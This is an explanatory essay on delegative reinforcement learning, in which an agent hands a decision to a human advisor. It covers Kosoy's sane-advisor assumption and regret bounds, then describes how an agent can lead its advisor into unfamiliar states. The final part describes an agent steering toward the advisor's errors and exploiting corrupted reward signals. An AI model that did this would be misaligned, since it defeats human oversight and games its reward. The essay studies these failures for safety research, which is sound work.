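# When an agent that asks for help leads its advisor into situations the advisor does not understand

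## Why would a learning agent ask a human for help, and who decides where it asks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting. The agent does not know at first how the world responds to its actions, so it tries them, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For tasks such as surgery, where a single mistake can be irreversible, some researchers have studied agents that can hand a decision to a human when they are unsure which actions are safe. The human is called the advisor, and handing over a single decision is called delegation.

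Much of the theory uses a model called the Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on the present action. It needs little notation:

- A state s is the situation the agent is in.
- An action a moves the world from state s to state t with probability T(t | s, a).
- Each state pays a reward R(s), a number between 0 and 1.
- A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.
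- The time discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward n rounds away count γⁿ times as much as a reward now.
- The regret of a policy π is V(best) − V(π), where V is the expected discounted sum of rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1.

The discount γ sets how far ahead the agent plans. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or a hundred rounds when γ = 0.99, and rewards more than a few times that far away hardly count. Here, an agent "learns" a set of possible worlds if its regret shrinks to zero in every one of them as γ approaches 1. It can make mistakes early on, as long as they become negligible over a long enough horizon.

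### Mistakes that later play cannot repair

Some mistakes lead to a trap, a state from which even perfect play cannot recover the lost value. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the smallest possible example. The agent has two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it receives a reward of 1 every round. If it ever takes b, it moves to a second state, where it stays forever and receives a reward of 0 whatever it does. Another world is identical except that a and b are swapped, and the agent does not know which world it is in.

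No algorithm does well in both worlds. Before its first move, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so it must take b first with the same probability p in each. In the first world, b is fatal, so the agent falls into the trap immediately with probability p. Falling gives it a regret of γ, because it still receives the starting state's reward of 1 for one round. In the second world, a is fatal, so the agent falls immediately with probability 1 − p. Its regret is therefore at least γp in the first world and at least γ(1 − p) in the second. These add up to γ, so at least one is γ/2 or more. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.495, about half of everything the agent could have gained, and a longer horizon brings it closer to one half. The first move reveals which world the agent is in, but by then the agent is either in the trap or out of danger.

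Ordinary exploration makes things worse. In a common method, the agent picks an action at random in a small share of rounds so that it never stops learning. Suppose the agent is in the first world, favours a, and picks at random 1% of the time. It then takes b in one round out of 200 on average, and has a less than 1% chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 rounds. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of the usual kind over broad enough classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

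Those guarantees can still count as good because the theory often assumes there are no traps, which excludes both worlds of the example. Another approach is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to the beginning after each one. With episodes of ten rounds, the agent in the example loses at most ten rounds of reward, finds out which action is fatal, and plays perfectly from then on. A subtler approach keeps the single run but measures each stretch of play only against what was still possible at its start. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), which calls the two-action dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem, objects that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because every action available there is equally good. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulator, but they avoid the problem and are of no use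 to a designer whose system gets one run in a world with real traps.

The remaining option is to use knowledge that the agent does not have to gather by experiment. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that no method can guarantee a good result if the same action is a trap in some worlds and necessary for success in others, and nothing observable distinguishes those worlds beforehand. Any guarantee is therefore limited by prior knowledge. For tasks that people already perform, somebody has that knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine. Kosoy keeps a human in the loop rather than having a designer write the knowledge down as a formal rule, such as a list of forbidden actions, because much of what a skilled person knows is intuitive and hard to formalise.

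### Handing over one action

In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), Kosoy's version of the idea, the agent has its ordinary actions plus an extra one, ⊥, which means "pass". When the agent passes, the round goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the current state s and plays ⊥.
2. The advisor chooses an ordinary action b, with probability υ(b | s), where υ is the advisor's policy.
3. The action b changes the world exactly as if the agent had taken it, so the next state is t with probability T(t | s, b).
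4. The agent observes both b and t, and the reward follows from the state.

In the two-action example, the agent needs to let its advisor act only once. An advisor who knows which world they are in takes the safe action. The agent sees which action the advisor took and that nothing bad happened, then repeats that action forever. Its regret is zero in both worlds.

Delegation in this sense is more than advice, because the advisor's choice takes effect. Plaut and colleagues use a slightly different protocol, in which the advisor shows what they would do and the agent then selects its own action. The advisor cannot decline to answer in either model. In every state, υ has to put all its probability on ordinary actions, even where a real person would rather not choose.

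The agent doesn't pass every time because the advisor may be safe without being very good. In the discussion below *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy gives an example with three actions, where the first leads to a trap, the second gives a reward of 0 and the third gives a reward of 1. An advisor who almost never takes the first, and takes the third only slightly more often than the second, gets about half of the possible reward, and so does an agent that always passes. An agent that passes for a while, notes which action the advisor takes most often and then sticks to it gets close to the full reward. So the agent has to judge when to pass, and in the 2019 paper it uses a fixed test. At intervals it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, from a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and works out what would be best if that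 hypothesis were true. In each round it takes the resulting action if it can be confident that the action is safe, and otherwise it passes.

### From "ask for help" to a guarantee

The practice of having a learner ask for help is older than the theory. *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), a University of Massachusetts Amherst dissertation that Kosoy cites as a 1997 technical report, studied a learner that could ask for an action during training. It asked either at a steady rate or when it was uncertain, meaning that its value estimates for the available actions were close together. This measure of uncertainty is misleading in a maze, where a wrong turn usually adds only a few steps. The true values of the actions are therefore similar almost everywhere, and the learner appears uncertain even when it has nothing left to learn.

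This early work included no proofs about regret. Kosoy's first step towards one was the delegative inverse setting of 2017, in which the advisor knows both the world and the reward and the agent knows neither. The agent had to learn from the advisor both what was safe and what was worth pursuing. This required a strong assumption that the advisor was more likely to take the best action than any other. In October of that year, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) let the agent see the reward and restricted the worlds to finite Markov decision processes. With these changes, the advisor only had to avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal one some of the time. The guarantee was also weaker. Over a horizon of n rounds, total regret grows at most like n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) in the inverse setting. For a million rounds, ignoring constant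 factors, that is about 32,000 compared with 10,000. Both figures are small relative to a million, as learning requires.

The 2019 paper is a tidier version of the October result, written for a workshop on safe machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, said in its announcement, *New paper* (2019), that the aim is a deep understanding of learning systems that have a human in the loop and come with formal guarantees. MIRI also conceded that the models still rely on many unrealistic simplifications. When Plaut and colleagues surveyed this line of work in 2025, they knew of only two earlier papers, Kosoy's among them, that used outside help to bound lost reward in worlds where some errors are permanent. Both assumed a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues' result allows infinitely many, but it measures the agent against the advisor,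 while Kosoy's measures it against the best possible policy.

### The advisor answers where the agent has gone

In all of these schemes the agent decides when to ask, whereas in other designs a human watches and decides when to step in. The agent also has a large part in deciding where it asks. The state in which it asks for help depends on everything that happened before, and once the agent has learned a little, most of that is the result of its own actions. An advisor working alone would have made different choices and arrived in different states, so the agent may often reach states that the advisor would almost never reach.

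That matters for what anyone can infer from an advisor's record. Suppose the advisor is an engineer who has run a power station for twenty years without an accident. Her record is good evidence about υ(b | s), but only for the states s that came up in those years under her own way of running the station. If the agent brings her to one of those states, the record still applies, because in Kosoy's finite model the advisor's answer depends only on the current state and not on who brought it about. If the agent brings her to a state that never occurred in those years, the record gives no direct evidence about her answer. She might reason well from general principles, or she might do what always worked before and be badly wrong. Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the advisor behaves safely in every state of the model, however the agent and advisor got there.

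This difficulty can be easy to miss because "unfamiliar" could mean unfamiliar to the agent or to the advisor. Plaut and colleagues want their agent to ask for help in situations unlike anything in the agent's own experience. The agent can measure this using its own history and a measure of distance between states. Whether a situation is unfamiliar to the advisor depends on the advisor's history, most of which the agent has never seen.

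A situation can be unfamiliar to the agent, to the advisor, or to both. Suppose a self-driving car that learned in a dry city encounters snow for the first time, with a backup driver who grew up in the mountains. The driver is familiar with snow, so asking for help works as intended. In a second case, a control system has held a chemical plant for months at a temperature no human operator ever used. Every reading is familiar to the agent, so a rule that triggers a request only when something looks new to it would trigger none, even though an operator who took over would face unfamiliar conditions. In a third case, the car encounters its first snow and the driver has never seen snow either. The car asks just as readily as it did with the driver from the mountains, because the snow is equally far from its past experience.

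## What does delegative reinforcement learning require of the advisor?

An action the agent hasn't tried may be a trap or the only way to succeed. DRL gets past this problem by making two assumptions about the advisor. The first is that anything the advisor might do is safe, so the agent can do it too. The second is that the best action is always among the things the advisor might do, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 and usually small.

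### Safe in every state, optimal some of the time

Write V(s, γ) for the expected discounted reward of the best possible policy from state s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 as before. The value of taking action a once in s and playing perfectly from then on is

Q(s, a, γ) = (1 − γ)·R(s) + γ·Σ T(t | s, a)·V(t, γ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states t. Let V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a) be the limits of these values as γ approaches 1. A loss that lasts for a fixed number of rounds vanishes in this limit, and only permanent losses remain. The definition needs two sets of actions:

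- A⁰(s) contains the actions with the highest Q⁰(s, a). These are the safe actions, which keep the best attainable long-run value.
- A*(s) contains the actions with the highest Q(s, a, γ) for every γ close enough to 1. These are the optimal actions for any agent that plans far enough ahead.

In Definition 8 of the 2019 paper, an advisor with policy υ is ε-sane for a Markov decision process when two clauses hold in every state s:

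- (i) Safety: υ(a | s) > 0 only for actions a in A⁰(s).
- (ii) Optimality: υ(a | s) > ε for at least one action a in A*(s).

Clause (i) excludes only losses that later play could not recover, so a safe action can still be a poor choice. Suppose a driver receives a reward of 1 in every round spent on the road. Leaving the road leads to a field, where the reward is 0, and the driver is back on the road one round later. The loss from one detour is γ(1 − γ), which is about 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and about 0.0001 when γ = 0.9999. This loss vanishes as γ approaches 1, so leaving the road is a safe action. An advisor who leaves the road 99% of the time satisfies both clauses for any ε below 0.01, but receives only about half of the possible reward.

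The definition constrains the advisor everywhere but does not require it to be nearly optimal, though people sometimes summarise it that way. Kosoy's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state in which each action is like pulling the lever of a different slot machine. A bad pull wastes one round and changes nothing afterwards, so every action is safe. With ten levers, an advisor who picks at random takes the best one 10% of the time and is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. If the best lever gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, this advisor has a regret of 0.9.

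"Everywhere" covers every state that some sequence of actions can reach from the start, no matter who takes them. The proof in Kosoy's October 2017 post sets aside only the states that nobody can reach. In a comment on that post, michaelcohen took this step to mean that the result covers only ergodic worlds, roughly those in which the agent can always get back to where it was. That seems to be a misreading, because an agent can reach a trap from the start even if it can never leave, so traps stay in the model. The October version does exempt states in which the advisor or the reward signal has become unreliable, but Definition 8 has no such exemption. According to MIRI, the paper left that part out to save space.

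### How the condition changed between 2017 and 2019

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the best action to be the advisor's most likely one, and also limits how probable every other action can be. An action that loses an amount L of value can be at most e^(−βL) times as probable as the most likely action, where β measures how rational the advisor is. The random advisor in the bandit fails this condition because it is equally likely to choose any of the ten levers, and nine of them lose value.

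The parameter β also has to grow faster than the horizon to the power 2/3. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds and β = 100, an action that wastes one round's reward loses about 0.001 of the total, so the advisor may take it up to 90% as often as the best action. An action that destroys half of all future reward can be at most e^(−50) times as probable as the best action, or about 2 in 10²².

Kosoy describes the October 2017 condition, which requires a sane advisor, as much weaker than this one, but it is weaker only for ordinary mistakes and is stricter for fatal ones. A sane advisor must have exactly zero chance of stepping into a trap, while the earlier condition allowed a tiny chance as long as it shrank quickly enough with the horizon.

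Clause (ii) also changed slightly between October 2017 and 2019. In the October version, the advisor only needs to give probability above ε to a nearly optimal action, such as one that collects the same rewards in a slightly worse order. With γ = 0.99, postponing a reward of 1 by one round lowers the value by at most 0.0001, while losing it altogether lowers the value by up to 0.01. The 2019 version requires the action to be strictly best.

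### The agent must also believe it

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses. Hypothesis k pairs a guess Tᵏ about how the world responds to actions with a guess υᵏ about how the advisor behaves. All hypotheses share the same states, actions and rewards. Theorem 1, the paper's main result, requires every υᵏ to be ε-sane in the world described by the matching Tᵏ, and its guarantee holds when one of the hypotheses is true.

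The assumption restricts the agent's beliefs as well as the advisor's behaviour. A designer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the operator will misjudge some emergency can't include that possibility among the agent's hypotheses, because a hypothesis with a fallible operator violates clause (i). As a result, the agent can't learn from any observation that its advisor is incompetent. If the advisor does something that has zero probability under every remaining hypothesis, the agent's belief update involves a division by zero, and Kosoy allows the belief to become anything, for example the uniform distribution it started from.

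### From the assumption to an algorithm

The designer chooses two numbers, an interval length T and a threshold η below which the agent discards a hypothesis. Both depend on γ, so the designer has to know the horizon from the start. For each hypothesis k, the designer also fixes a policy πᵏ that is optimal in world k and only takes actions the advisor would take with probability above ε under that hypothesis. Clause (ii) guarantees that such a policy exists. The agent begins with equal belief in all N hypotheses and then proceeds as follows.

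1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it draws a hypothesis j at random, in proportion to its current beliefs.
2. In each round, it looks up the action a that πʲ takes in the current state s.
3. It computes υᵏ(a | s) for every surviving hypothesis k. If all these probabilities are above zero, it takes a. If even one is zero, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
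5. It sets to zero its belief in any hypothesis that has fallen below η, and rescales the rest.

Step 3 is only a calculation, and the real advisor acts only when the agent delegates. If the drawn hypothesis j is dropped partway through an interval, the agent stops pursuing an optimum. For the rest of the interval, it takes any action that passes the test in step 3 and delegates if none does.

In the two-action example from the previous section, b is fatal in the first world and a is fatal in the second. A sane advisor never takes a fatal action, so the advisor takes a with certainty under hypothesis 1 and b with certainty under hypothesis 2. Suppose the first world is the real one and the agent draws hypothesis 2. It looks up b, finds that υ¹(b | s) = 0, and delegates. The advisor takes a, which is impossible under hypothesis 2, so only hypothesis 1 remains. Action a now passes the test,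 and the agent takes it in every later round.

The test may let the agent act alone in a state where it has never seen the advisor act, relying on what its hypotheses imply about the advisor there. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two operating manuals its advisor follows, and the manuals differ in a thousand states. A single delegation in one of those states can settle the question for all of them. This is why the guarantee depends on the number of hypotheses and has no term for the number of states.

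The threshold η lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force the agent to delegate. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis by bad luck, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1). To handle this in the proof, Kosoy first analyses an imaginary setting in which the agent learns the true hypothesis whenever it is about to discard that hypothesis. The real setting differs from the imaginary one by an amount proportional to ηN.

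### Where the proof uses each clause

Clause (i) makes every step safe. When the agent acts alone, the true hypothesis is among those it has tested, so the true advisor might have taken the same action. Clause (i) then implies that the action is safe. When the agent delegates, the advisor chooses the action, so it is also safe by clause (i). The long-run value V⁰ of the current state therefore does not fall on average, however long the agent plays.

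That allows Kosoy to treat the intervals almost as separate episodes without resetting the world. Let t̄ be how many rounds' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses. The agent may end an interval in a worse state than it could have, by at most about t̄(1 − γ). About 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals fit into the horizon, so these losses add up to at most roughly t̄/T. With γ = 0.99, T = 10 and t̄ = 2, ten intervals lose at most about 0.02 each, or 0.2 in all. One trap would break this bound, because every later interval would begin in a state where the value is already lost.

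Clause (ii) keeps the agent from delegating forever. Without it, the best action in some state could be one the advisor never takes. That action would fail the test in step 3 every time, so even after finding the true hypothesis, the agent would delegate on every visit to that state, with nothing left to learn from doing so.

Clause (ii) also makes delegation informative. When the agent delegates because its proposed action failed the test, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis, but with probability zero under some other surviving hypothesis. Each surviving hypothesis has a probability of at least η, so watching the advisor reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least about ηε/e on average when ε is small, where e ≈ 2.718. The agent can't remove more than its initial uncertainty of ln N, which limits the expected number of delegations. With ten hypotheses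 and η = 0.01, the limit is about 6,000 for ε = 0.1 and about 626,000 for ε = 0.001.

### What an unhelpful advisor costs

Let m be the number of ordinary actions. Theorem 1 bounds the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant C times the sum of four terms.

| Term | Where the loss comes from |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis and lose its protection against traps |
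| t̄ / T | Recoverable mistakes leave the agent in a slightly worse state when an interval ends |
| √((1 − γ)·T·ln N / η) | The agent follows a wrong hypothesis until the rewards expose it |
| ((1 − γ)·T·ln N / η²)·(1/ε + m) | The advisor may play poorly in the rounds the agent delegates |

A smaller η reduces the first term and raises the last two, and a longer T reduces the second and raises the last two. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. That gives Corollary 1, which bounds the regret under each hypothesis separately:

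regret < C·Ξ·(1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + m)·(t̄ + 1)]^(1/4).

Halving this bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. The corollary also limits delegation. For any number K, the probability of more than K delegations is at most

C·(Ξ·(1 − γ)^(1/4) + D/K), where D = [N⁶·(ln N)³·(1/ε + m)³ / (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

The typical number of delegations therefore grows no faster than the fourth root of the horizon. A horizon 10,000 times as long allows about ten times as many delegations, so the agent delegates in a smaller share of its rounds.

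The cost of an advisor who rarely shows the best action can be read off these formulas. With ten actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises 1/ε + m from 20 to 1,010. The regret bound grows with the fourth root of this quantity, so it rises by a factor of only about 2.7. D rises by a factor of about 19. Corollary 1 also has a condition on the discount, which becomes harder to meet:

1 − γ ≤ (t̄ + 1)³ / (N²·ln N) · min(ε, 1/m).

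With ten hypotheses and t̄ = 1, the shortest horizon that satisfies it goes from about 290 rounds to about 29,000.

The factor of 2.7 looks mild because the bound falls so slowly as the horizon grows. Keeping the same regret bound as before requires a horizon about 50 times as long. Kosoy doesn't give a value for C, but if C were 1, the bound in this example would stay above 1, the largest regret possible, until the horizon reached 92 million rounds for ε = 0.1 or 4.7 billion for ε = 0.001. These horizons are so long mostly because of the factor N⁶. The formula is useful for seeing how the bound scales, but it would poorly predict the regret of any particular machine.

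When the advisor seldom shows the best action, waiting for near-certainty takes too many delegations, so the agent discards hypotheses earlier and runs a greater risk of discarding the true one. In the proof of Corollary 1, the best choice of η also grows with the fourth root of 1/ε + m, which raises the bound on that risk by the same factor of 2.7.

### An unsafe advisor has no price in the theorem

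These formulas have no term for how often or how badly the advisor breaks clause (i). An advisor that gives a fatal action a probability of even one in a million in a single reachable state isn't ε-sane for any ε, so Theorem 1 no longer applies. With clause (ii), the guarantee weakens gradually as ε falls and is lost only at ε = 0.

With such an advisor, the algorithm can turn a rare slip into a deliberate choice, though the agent might still do well, for example if it never visits the state in question. Suppose that in some state the advisor takes a fatal action f once in 10,000 times, and that the agent has two hypotheses left. Under the true one, f is fatal and the advisor takes it at that rate. Under the other, which the agent believes with probability 0.3, f is the best action and the advisor often takes it. If the agent draws the false hypothesis, it looks up the best action, f, and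 runs the test in step 3. The advisor's probability of taking f is above zero under both hypotheses, so the agent takes f without asking. The agent therefore has a 30% chance of falling into the trap, compared with 0.01% for the advisor alone. The test checks only whether the advisor's probability is above zero, which is harmless as long as clause (i) holds.

A follow-up from November 2017, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, puts a price on some breaches. It deals with worlds in which a catastrophe may strike in any round until someone averts it, so that every delay carries a risk of permanent loss. Under clause (i), the advisor would have to take the best available course against the catastrophe, which defeats the purpose if the agent is there to avert something the advisor can't. The follow-up therefore separates dangerous states, where the catastrophe still threatens, from safe states,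 where someone has averted it. In a dangerous state, the advisor may do anything at all with a small probability δ per round. The agent reasons about the remaining, well-behaved part of the advisor's policy, and δ enters the regret bound. In the most relevant cases, the bound is proportional to

δ·τ^(1/4)·(1 − γ)^(−3/4),

where τ is the expected number of rounds a good policy needs to reach a safe state.

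This weakens the bound much more than a small ε does. With a horizon of a million rounds, the last factor is about 32,000, so even a leak of one in 32,000 makes the bound useless if the constant in front is near 1. In the safe states the old rule still holds, with no loss of long-run value. The follow-up calls this reasonably realistic, because the agent only needs to be able to bring about a state of the world that the advisor would endorse and that holds no further danger beyond the advisor's abilities. This still assumes that the advisor makes no mistakes in a world the agent has rearranged.

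### A trap is a state that even a perfect player could not rescue

The value V(s, γ) in the definition of a safe action is a maximum over all policies. Whether a state is a trap therefore depends on what an optimal policy could still achieve from there, not on the advisor's abilities.

Suppose an aircraft can enter a spin that a perfect pilot would correct within a few rounds, after which the flight continues as before. The advisor has never trained for spins and would crash. With a reward of 1 for every round in the air and 0 after a crash, V⁰ is 1 both in level flight and in the spin, but the long-run value of the advisor's own policy in the spin is 0. A perfect pilot would lose at most a few rounds to the spin, so steering into it is a safe action in the sense of clause (i), and the spin is not a trap.

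Both clauses of the definition apply in a spin, as they do in any other state. If every action except one leads to a crash, clause (i) requires the advisor to choose the right one every time. This advisor fails that requirement, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to an agent that relies on them. For an advisor who meets it, the theorem is correct, and the agent's only reason to avoid spins is the few rounds lost to them.

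If V measured what the advisor could achieve from a state, entering the spin would lose all of that value and would instead count as unsafe. The mathematics allows other measures. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* defines an action as acceptable if a reference policy can still achieve at least as much in the long run after it. But that reference policy has to be as good as the best possible one, so entering a state that only the advisor can't handle still doesn't count as a loss.

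## How can an agent bring its advisor into a situation the advisor does not know?

There are four ways an agent can end up in a state that only its advisor can't handle. It can string together steps that the advisor rarely takes, change the world around the advisor, or hand over a plan halfway through without the reasoning behind it. Finally, if the advisor's mistakes raise the agent's reward, the agent benefits from going where the advisor makes them. Only this last way gives the agent an incentive to find the advisor's weak spots, and none of the four requires the agent to intend to mislead anyone.

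### Stringing together rare steps

A DRL agent acts alone when every hypothesis it still holds gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action. The agent applies this test to one action at a time, so a series of actions can pass at every step and still lead somewhere the advisor would almost never go. The agent in the following two-door example follows Kosoy's 2019 algorithm, but the example itself does not come from the literature.

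- The agent starts at home, where every round pays 0.6.
- Choosing "go on" three times in a row leads from home to a pair of doors. Turning back on the way leads straight home. The rounds on the way and at the doors also pay 0.6, so the walk itself costs nothing.
- Behind one door, every round pays 1 forever. Behind the other, every round pays 0 forever.
- In each round before the doors, the advisor goes on with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays at home or returns there. At the doors, the advisor has no idea which one is good and picks at random.

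This advisor is sane everywhere except at the doors. A perfect player would walk to the doors and choose the good one, so the long-run value at home and along the way is 1. Staying at home or turning back only wastes time, so both actions are safe. Going on is optimal, and the advisor does it with probability 0.05, so both clauses hold there for any ε below 0.05. At the doors, the advisor takes a fatal action half the time, which breaks clause (i).

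The agent holds two hypotheses. Under one, the left door is good and the advisor always takes it. Under the other, the same is true of the right door. One of the two is right about the doors, but both are wrong about the advisor, because Kosoy's theorem rules out any hypothesis in which the advisor guesses.

1. At home, it draws a hypothesis, say the one with the good door on the left. The best action is to go on.
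2. Under both hypotheses, the advisor would go on with probability 0.05. That is more than zero, so the agent goes on without asking, and does the same in the next two rounds.
3. At the doors, the best action under the drawn hypothesis is "left". Under the other hypothesis the advisor never takes the left door, so the agent delegates.
4. The advisor guesses.

The agent first asks for help in the one state where the advisor cannot give any. Half the time it loses everything, and its expected long-run value is 0.5, while staying at home would have given it 0.6. If the advisor picks the bad door, the agent finds out that something was wrong with its beliefs only once it is in the trap. The hypothesis that predicted the advisor's choice also predicted a good room behind that door, so what the agent sees is impossible under both hypotheses.

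Every action the agent takes by itself in this example is safe. It also asks for help when it should, when its hypotheses disagree about something that matters. The problem arises because the agent both follows a path that the advisor would seldom take and believes that the advisor will know what to do at the end of it.

How seldom the advisor would follow the path is easy to work out. If someone goes on with probability p in each round and needs k such steps in a row, the expected number of rounds until they arrive is

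(p^(−k) − 1) / (1 − p).

For p = 0.05 and k = 3, this is about 8,400 rounds, and the chance of arriving within 100 rounds is about 1.2%. Somebody who watched the advisor work alone for 100 rounds would therefore almost certainly never see the doors, and would have no reason to doubt the advisor's judgment. The gap grows quickly with the length of the path. With five steps, the advisor would need about 3.4 million rounds on average, while the agent would need five.

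But the advisor eventually gets there too, which limits what the example can prove. The table gives the expected value of three ways of playing, on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Horizon in rounds | Always staying at home | Advisor alone | Agent with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| 10,000 | 0.600 | 0.546 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.600 | 0.508 | 0.500 |

Over an unlimited horizon, the advisor is certain to end up at the doors and do as badly as the agent, so a defender of DRL could fairly say that this advisor was never fit for the job. The agent does harm by bringing the danger sooner. Within 100 rounds, the advisor alone has about a 0.6% chance of losing everything, while the agent with its advisor has a 50% chance. That difference could decide whether a person with a career of limited length, or a plant that will close in thirty years, avoids disaster. Kosoy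 defines safety in the limit as γ approaches 1, where this difference disappears.

The reward of 0.6 for staying at home also matters. If it were only 0.4, going to the doors would be worthwhile even with an advisor who guesses. An agent that knew its advisor would guess could compare the reward at home with the expected reward of 0.5 at the doors and choose the larger. The DRL agent can't make that comparison because none of its hypotheses allows for an advisor who guesses.

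Forbidding the agent from combining rare steps would not help either, because combining them is largely how it improves on its advisor. Even an advisor who knew the good door would, working alone, spend about 8,400 rounds on average earning 0.6 before reaching it. The agent would bring the advisor there in three steps and then collect a reward of 1 in nearly every round.

### Changing the world around the advisor

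The doors were there before the agent arrived. An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself, and Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in an online discussion with Kosoy. Taylor first asked why anyone should assume an advisor who can avoid catastrophic actions, since judging which actions are catastrophic requires some understanding of the AI's own model of the world. Taylor then gave an example. An AI is carrying out a plan to create a nuclear reactor, and the advisor doesn't understand how nuclear reactors work. This advisor may act sensibly when left alone, but there is little reason to expect the same once the AI has changed the surroundings. (Kosoy replied that an advisor who wouldn't build a reactor without an explanation gives the agent no licence to do so either.)

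In a Markov decision process, a half-built reactor is a state like any other, and a sane advisor handles it correctly by definition. But a person's actions depend on what they notice, which is only part of the state. Suppose an operator has learned to open valve 3 whenever the pressure rises. The agent then reroutes the pipes to save energy. Now opening valve 3 causes an explosion and only valve 4 is safe, but the gauge looks the same as before.

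Suppose the advisor's policy depends only on o(s), the part of state s that the advisor notices, so that υ(b | s) = υ(b | o(s)). Let s be the state with rising pressure before the rerouting and s′ the same state after it. The two look identical to the advisor, who therefore chooses each valve with the same probability in both. Clause (i) allows only valve 3 in s and only valve 4 in s′, so no policy that depends only on the gauge can satisfy the clause in both states, however experienced the operator is. Until the pipes were rerouted, s′ never came up and the operator's record was perfect.

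This operator is in one respect worse off than the advisor at the two doors, who at least knows that they are guessing. The operator sees a familiar gauge and acts with confidence, so they probably wouldn't decline to answer even if they could. Kosoy acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume that an advisor knows the traps of the real physical world, and considers it more realistic to assume that they know what would be a trap according to their own beliefs about it. The operator satisfies this weaker assumption, since opening valve 3 is correct given everything they believe about the plant.

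Kosoy's test restricts how an agent could make such a change, because an operator who never touches the pipes gives it no permission to reroute them. But large projects consist mostly of ordinary steps, such as ordering a pump, welding a pipe or pouring concrete. If the agent's hypotheses describe an advisor who occasionally does each of these, the agent can do them in sequence, just as it did on the way to the doors. The agent delegates any step that fails the test to the advisor, who may weld a pipe without knowing what it is for.

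The advisor is part of the world that the agent changes. Kosoy has pointed out that delegation can't be entirely free of side effects, although the model assumes it is, if only because the advisor will remember which actions they took. The model gives the advisor the same policy υ at the hundredth request as at the first, but a real advisor who has answered a hundred requests has had an experience that their earlier record doesn't include.

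### Handing over in the middle of a plan

An advisor can be unsure what to do even in familiar surroundings. Kosoy described this case in response to Taylor's opening question. A person's next action depends on both what they see and what they have in mind, such as a plan or a half-finished calculation. Learning theory, however, usually treats each action as depending only on the history of observations and actions. This is harmless in principle, because the history determines how likely each possible train of thought is, but inferring the train of thought from the history may take an impossible amount of computation.

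In an extreme case, a task begins with announcing the product of two large primes and ends with naming the primes. An advisor who does the whole task picks the primes first, multiplies them, and can easily name them at the end. An agent that imitates the advisor perfectly picks two primes of its own, announces the product, and then delegates the last step. The advisor now sees a 600-digit number. That number determines the answer, but if the primes are well chosen, nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. The advisor therefore can't continue, even though the agent has done nothing the advisor wouldn't have done.

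Everyday tasks have the same structure in a milder form. A chess player who takes over a game just after a knight sacrifice has to find the follow-up that justified it. If the same position had come from their own play, they would already know the next move. The advisor's real policy is υ(b | s, m), where m stands for what they have in mind. The advisor's record covers only pairs of s and m in which their own earlier thinking produced m. After a handover, m is missing, even if s is in the record.

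Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a written diary of their reasoning, which the agent would then have to keep as well. The agent could also hand over longer stretches of work, so that the advisor can at least follow their own plan for a while. Kosoy considered this for a different reason, that nobody can be ready to act at every moment if actions follow one another quickly. Treating everything the advisor does in an interval as one large action would solve that problem, but Kosoy noted that it adds an exponential penalty to the regret bound.

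The bound in Corollary 1 shows where the penalty comes from. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the quantity 1/ε + m (where m here is the number of actions) equals 20. An interval of five rounds allows 100,000 sequences of actions. If the advisor takes the best action one time in ten in each round, independently, they produce the best sequence once in 100,000 intervals. With sequences in place of single actions, the quantity is about 200,000, and each additional round multiplies it by ten.

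### Steering towards the advisor's mistakes

On the three routes described so far, a more competent advisor would make the trip more attractive to the agent. If the advisor knew which door was good, the walk would be worth 1 to the agent instead of 0.5. The agent gains nothing from the advisor's ignorance and ends up relying on an ignorant advisor by accident. This changes when the advisor's mistakes raise the agent's reward.

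*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. Such an agent may prefer states where a sensory error gives it the maximum observed reward, even though the true reward is small. They found that traditional reinforcement learning methods do poorly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

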